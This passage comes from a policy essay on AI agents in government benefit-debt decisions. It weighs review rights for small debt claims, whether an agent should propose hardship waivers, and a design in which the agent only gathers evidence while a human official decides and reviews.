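Canada's directive assigns one level to a whole system, whereas this table assigns a level to each proposed outcome. The same agent might reclaim 20 euros from one carer and 3,600 from another, so a single level would be too strict for the smaller claim or too lax for the larger one.

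People should have a right to review when a decision takes money from them, even a small amount. Chaney suggests that some low-risk uses may not need review rights, but Landau and colleagues define a low-risk system as one that does not harm individuals when it malfunctions, and even a wrong debt of 20 euros harms the person charged. If 2% of 50,000 small adjustments a year each led to a five-minute review by phone, the calls would take only about 83 hours.

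### Should an agent propose discretionary decisions?

Suppose Costa does owe the 3,600 euros, and the law lets an official waive a debt if repaying it would cause hardship. No formula defines hardship. Should the agent propose whether to waive the debt?

The main objection is that software may apply fixed criteria where the law requires someone to consider the individual. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns drafters of Australian bills about this. Its examples of judgement include deciding whether a person has made reasonable efforts and whether to start an investigation. Chaney's bill would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

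Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner quoted by iTnews, objected that the government's disability insurance bill would instead make automated decisions harder to review. The bill would replace ordinary internal review with a power to intervene. UTS (2026) points out that officials use such powers in visa cases only in highly exceptional circumstances.

Supporters of automation can point out that officials exercise discretion unevenly. One may waive Costa's debt while another refuses an identical request. The Attorney-General's Department lists consistency, speed and less human bias among the possible benefits. An agent might also notice rent arrears on page 40 of a file when a busy official would never read that far.

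Much of the disagreement is about whether a proposal counts as automation. A ban that covers only final decisions would let an agent recommend full recovery and an official sign it within a minute. The experiments on human review suggest that such a recommendation can lead even experts away from a correct answer. But a ban on all assistance would also stop the agent from finding the arrears.

It would be better for the agent to gather evidence without recommending an outcome. It could collect details of Costa's income, rent and debts, along with past waivers in similar cases. The official would then decide and write her own reasons. If the agent could recommend waivers but not refusals, officials would soon treat the absence of a recommendation as advice to refuse.

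This arrangement gives up some consistency, and the agent's choice of past cases could still influence the official. Costa should therefore receive those cases with her file, so that she can cite others in response. A person should also conduct the review. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises agencies to consider excluding the review of decisions from automation, and a second person's judgement matters most when a decision is discretionary.
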